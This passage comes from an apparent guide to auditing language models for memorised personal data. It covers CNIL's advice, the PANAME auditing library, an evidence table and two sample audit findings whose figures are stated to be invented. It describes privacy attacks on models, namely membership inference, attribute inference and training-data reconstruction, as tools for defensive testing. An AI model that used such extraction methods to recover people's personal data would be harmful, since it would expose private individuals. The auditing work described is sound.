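A developer that wants to treat its model as anonymous has to investigate more than one person's data. CNIL lists signs that a model may have memorised personal data, including names and exact birth dates in the training set, rare or duplicated records, and many parameters relative to the amount of data. In most cases the developer also has to run attack tests, and CNIL recommends starting with the easiest ones.

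CNIL gives the example of a hospital that trains a language model on public text and then fine-tunes it on pseudonymised medical reports. Simple queries extract personal data from the public text, but not from the reports. The hospital can stop testing and treat the medical data as equally easy to extract, or it can use stronger attacks to find out whether the risk is different.

A model that passes quick tests may still have memorised personal data, and a model that resists one kind of attack may be vulnerable to another. A finding of anonymity can also become outdated. If a new technique later extracts personal data, the provider may have to notify the CNIL of a data breach within 72 hours.

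To make such tests easier, CNIL built a software library called PANAME (Privacy Auditing of AI Models) with France's cybersecurity agency (ANSSI), France's digital regulation unit (PEReN) and a privacy research project led by the research institute Inria. CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) announced the project in June 2025. The partners planned to publish the library in autumn 2026, and Lausson (2026), in *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*, dates the first version to 7 December.

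CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026), a call for volunteers to try the library, covers membership inference and two other kinds of attack:

- Attribute inference starts with a partial profile, such as age, sex and postcode, and tries different values for a missing detail, such as income. If the model responds with much more confidence to one value, that value may be the true one.
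- Reconstruction tries to regenerate training data. With a face-recognition model, for example, an attacker can start with random pixels and adjust them step by step until the model recognises a particular person.

Attribute inference is the most relevant to Verhoeck's number because it resembles comparing the number's probability after her name with the probabilities of other numbers. One version of membership inference requires training extra models with and without the data in question, which would be very expensive for a large language model.

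Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library* reports that about thirty companies tried the library before its release. PANAME connects to a model, sets up the test data, runs the attacks, calculates risk measures and writes a report. It can work with a model's outputs alone or with internal values such as token scores, the loss and gradients. None of its three attacks requires a dictionary of features. The partners warn that a negative result cannot definitively rule out a leak.

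An audit of this kind can involve processing personal data. CNIL requires the volunteers to identify a legal basis, work in a secure environment, restrict access to the results and not use them to make decisions about individuals. An auditor who tests Verhoeck's number should take similar care and leave the number out of the report.

### What each result supports

An audit report or a reply to an access request should not claim more than its evidence supports:

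| Evidence | What the report can conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A person feature | The model's activations distinguish text about this person from other text | Whether the model memorised any particular fact about them |
| No person feature | This dictionary has no feature for the person that the search could find | Whether the model memorised data about them |
| A known-name signal | The model responds to the name differently from invented names | Which person it associates with the name, and which facts it memorised |
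| An ablation that passes the controls | The feature helps the model produce this item | Where the model stores the item |
| A text readout of an activation | There is a claim to check by other means | Whether the claim is true, and whether it came from the activation |
| Repeated extraction of a hard-to-guess item, without hints in the prompt | The model memorised the item and outputs it at roughly the measured rate for these prompts | Which page it came from, and what else the model memorised |
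| Failed extraction | The item did not appear in this number of attempts with these prompts | Whether another prompt would produce it |

Only repeated extraction supports a firm statement that the model memorised a particular item. Evidence from inside the model can help explain how it produces the item, or suggest what to test next.

### Two sample findings

The figures in both findings are invented to show how an auditor might report such results. In both cases the auditor tested one version of a model with downloadable weights and switched off web search.

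For Donald Trump's date of birth, the finding could be:

> The model memorised Donald Trump's date of birth. We asked for it with six wordings in English and six in Dutch, and sampled 50 answers to each at temperature 1. The model gave 14 June 1946 in 594 of 600 answers. It never gave this date when we used invented names in the same prompts. A dictionary for one middle layer contains a feature that is active mainly on text about Mr Trump. When we ablated it, the share of correct answers fell from 99% to 31%, but the model could still give other politicians' dates of birth. Changing each of 20 other features by the same amount left the share above 97%. The feature therefore helps the model produce the date, perhaps by helping it recognise the name. We do not know where the weights store the date or which training documents it came from. This finding covers only his date of birth and this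 version of the model.

For Verhoeck, the auditor would have to explain a negative result:

> We found no evidence that the model memorised Ms Verhoeck's mobile number, but we cannot rule it out, because other prompts might still recover it. She gave us the number for this test. We used six prompts in Dutch and six in English that contained her name but none of the digits after 04. The highest probability the model gave her number was 1 in 60 million, compared with 1 in 100 million for a blind guess. For that prompt, 801 of 9,999 random mobile numbers were more probable than hers. With 12 prompts, a best result like this would not be unusual by chance. We also sampled 3,000 answers, in case the model wrote the number in a different format, and none contained it. The model completed her work email address correctly when we gave it her name and the clinic's domain, but it also produced addresses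 in the same format for 46 of 50 invented employees, so this is not evidence of memorisation. We found no feature for Ms Verhoeck in a dictionary for one layer. We would expect this for someone with about forty web pages, whether or not the model memorised anything about her. Features for physiotherapy were no more active on her name than on 300 similar invented names. We did not test her date of birth or the news report about her planning objection, and the developer has not told us whether her web pages were in the training data.
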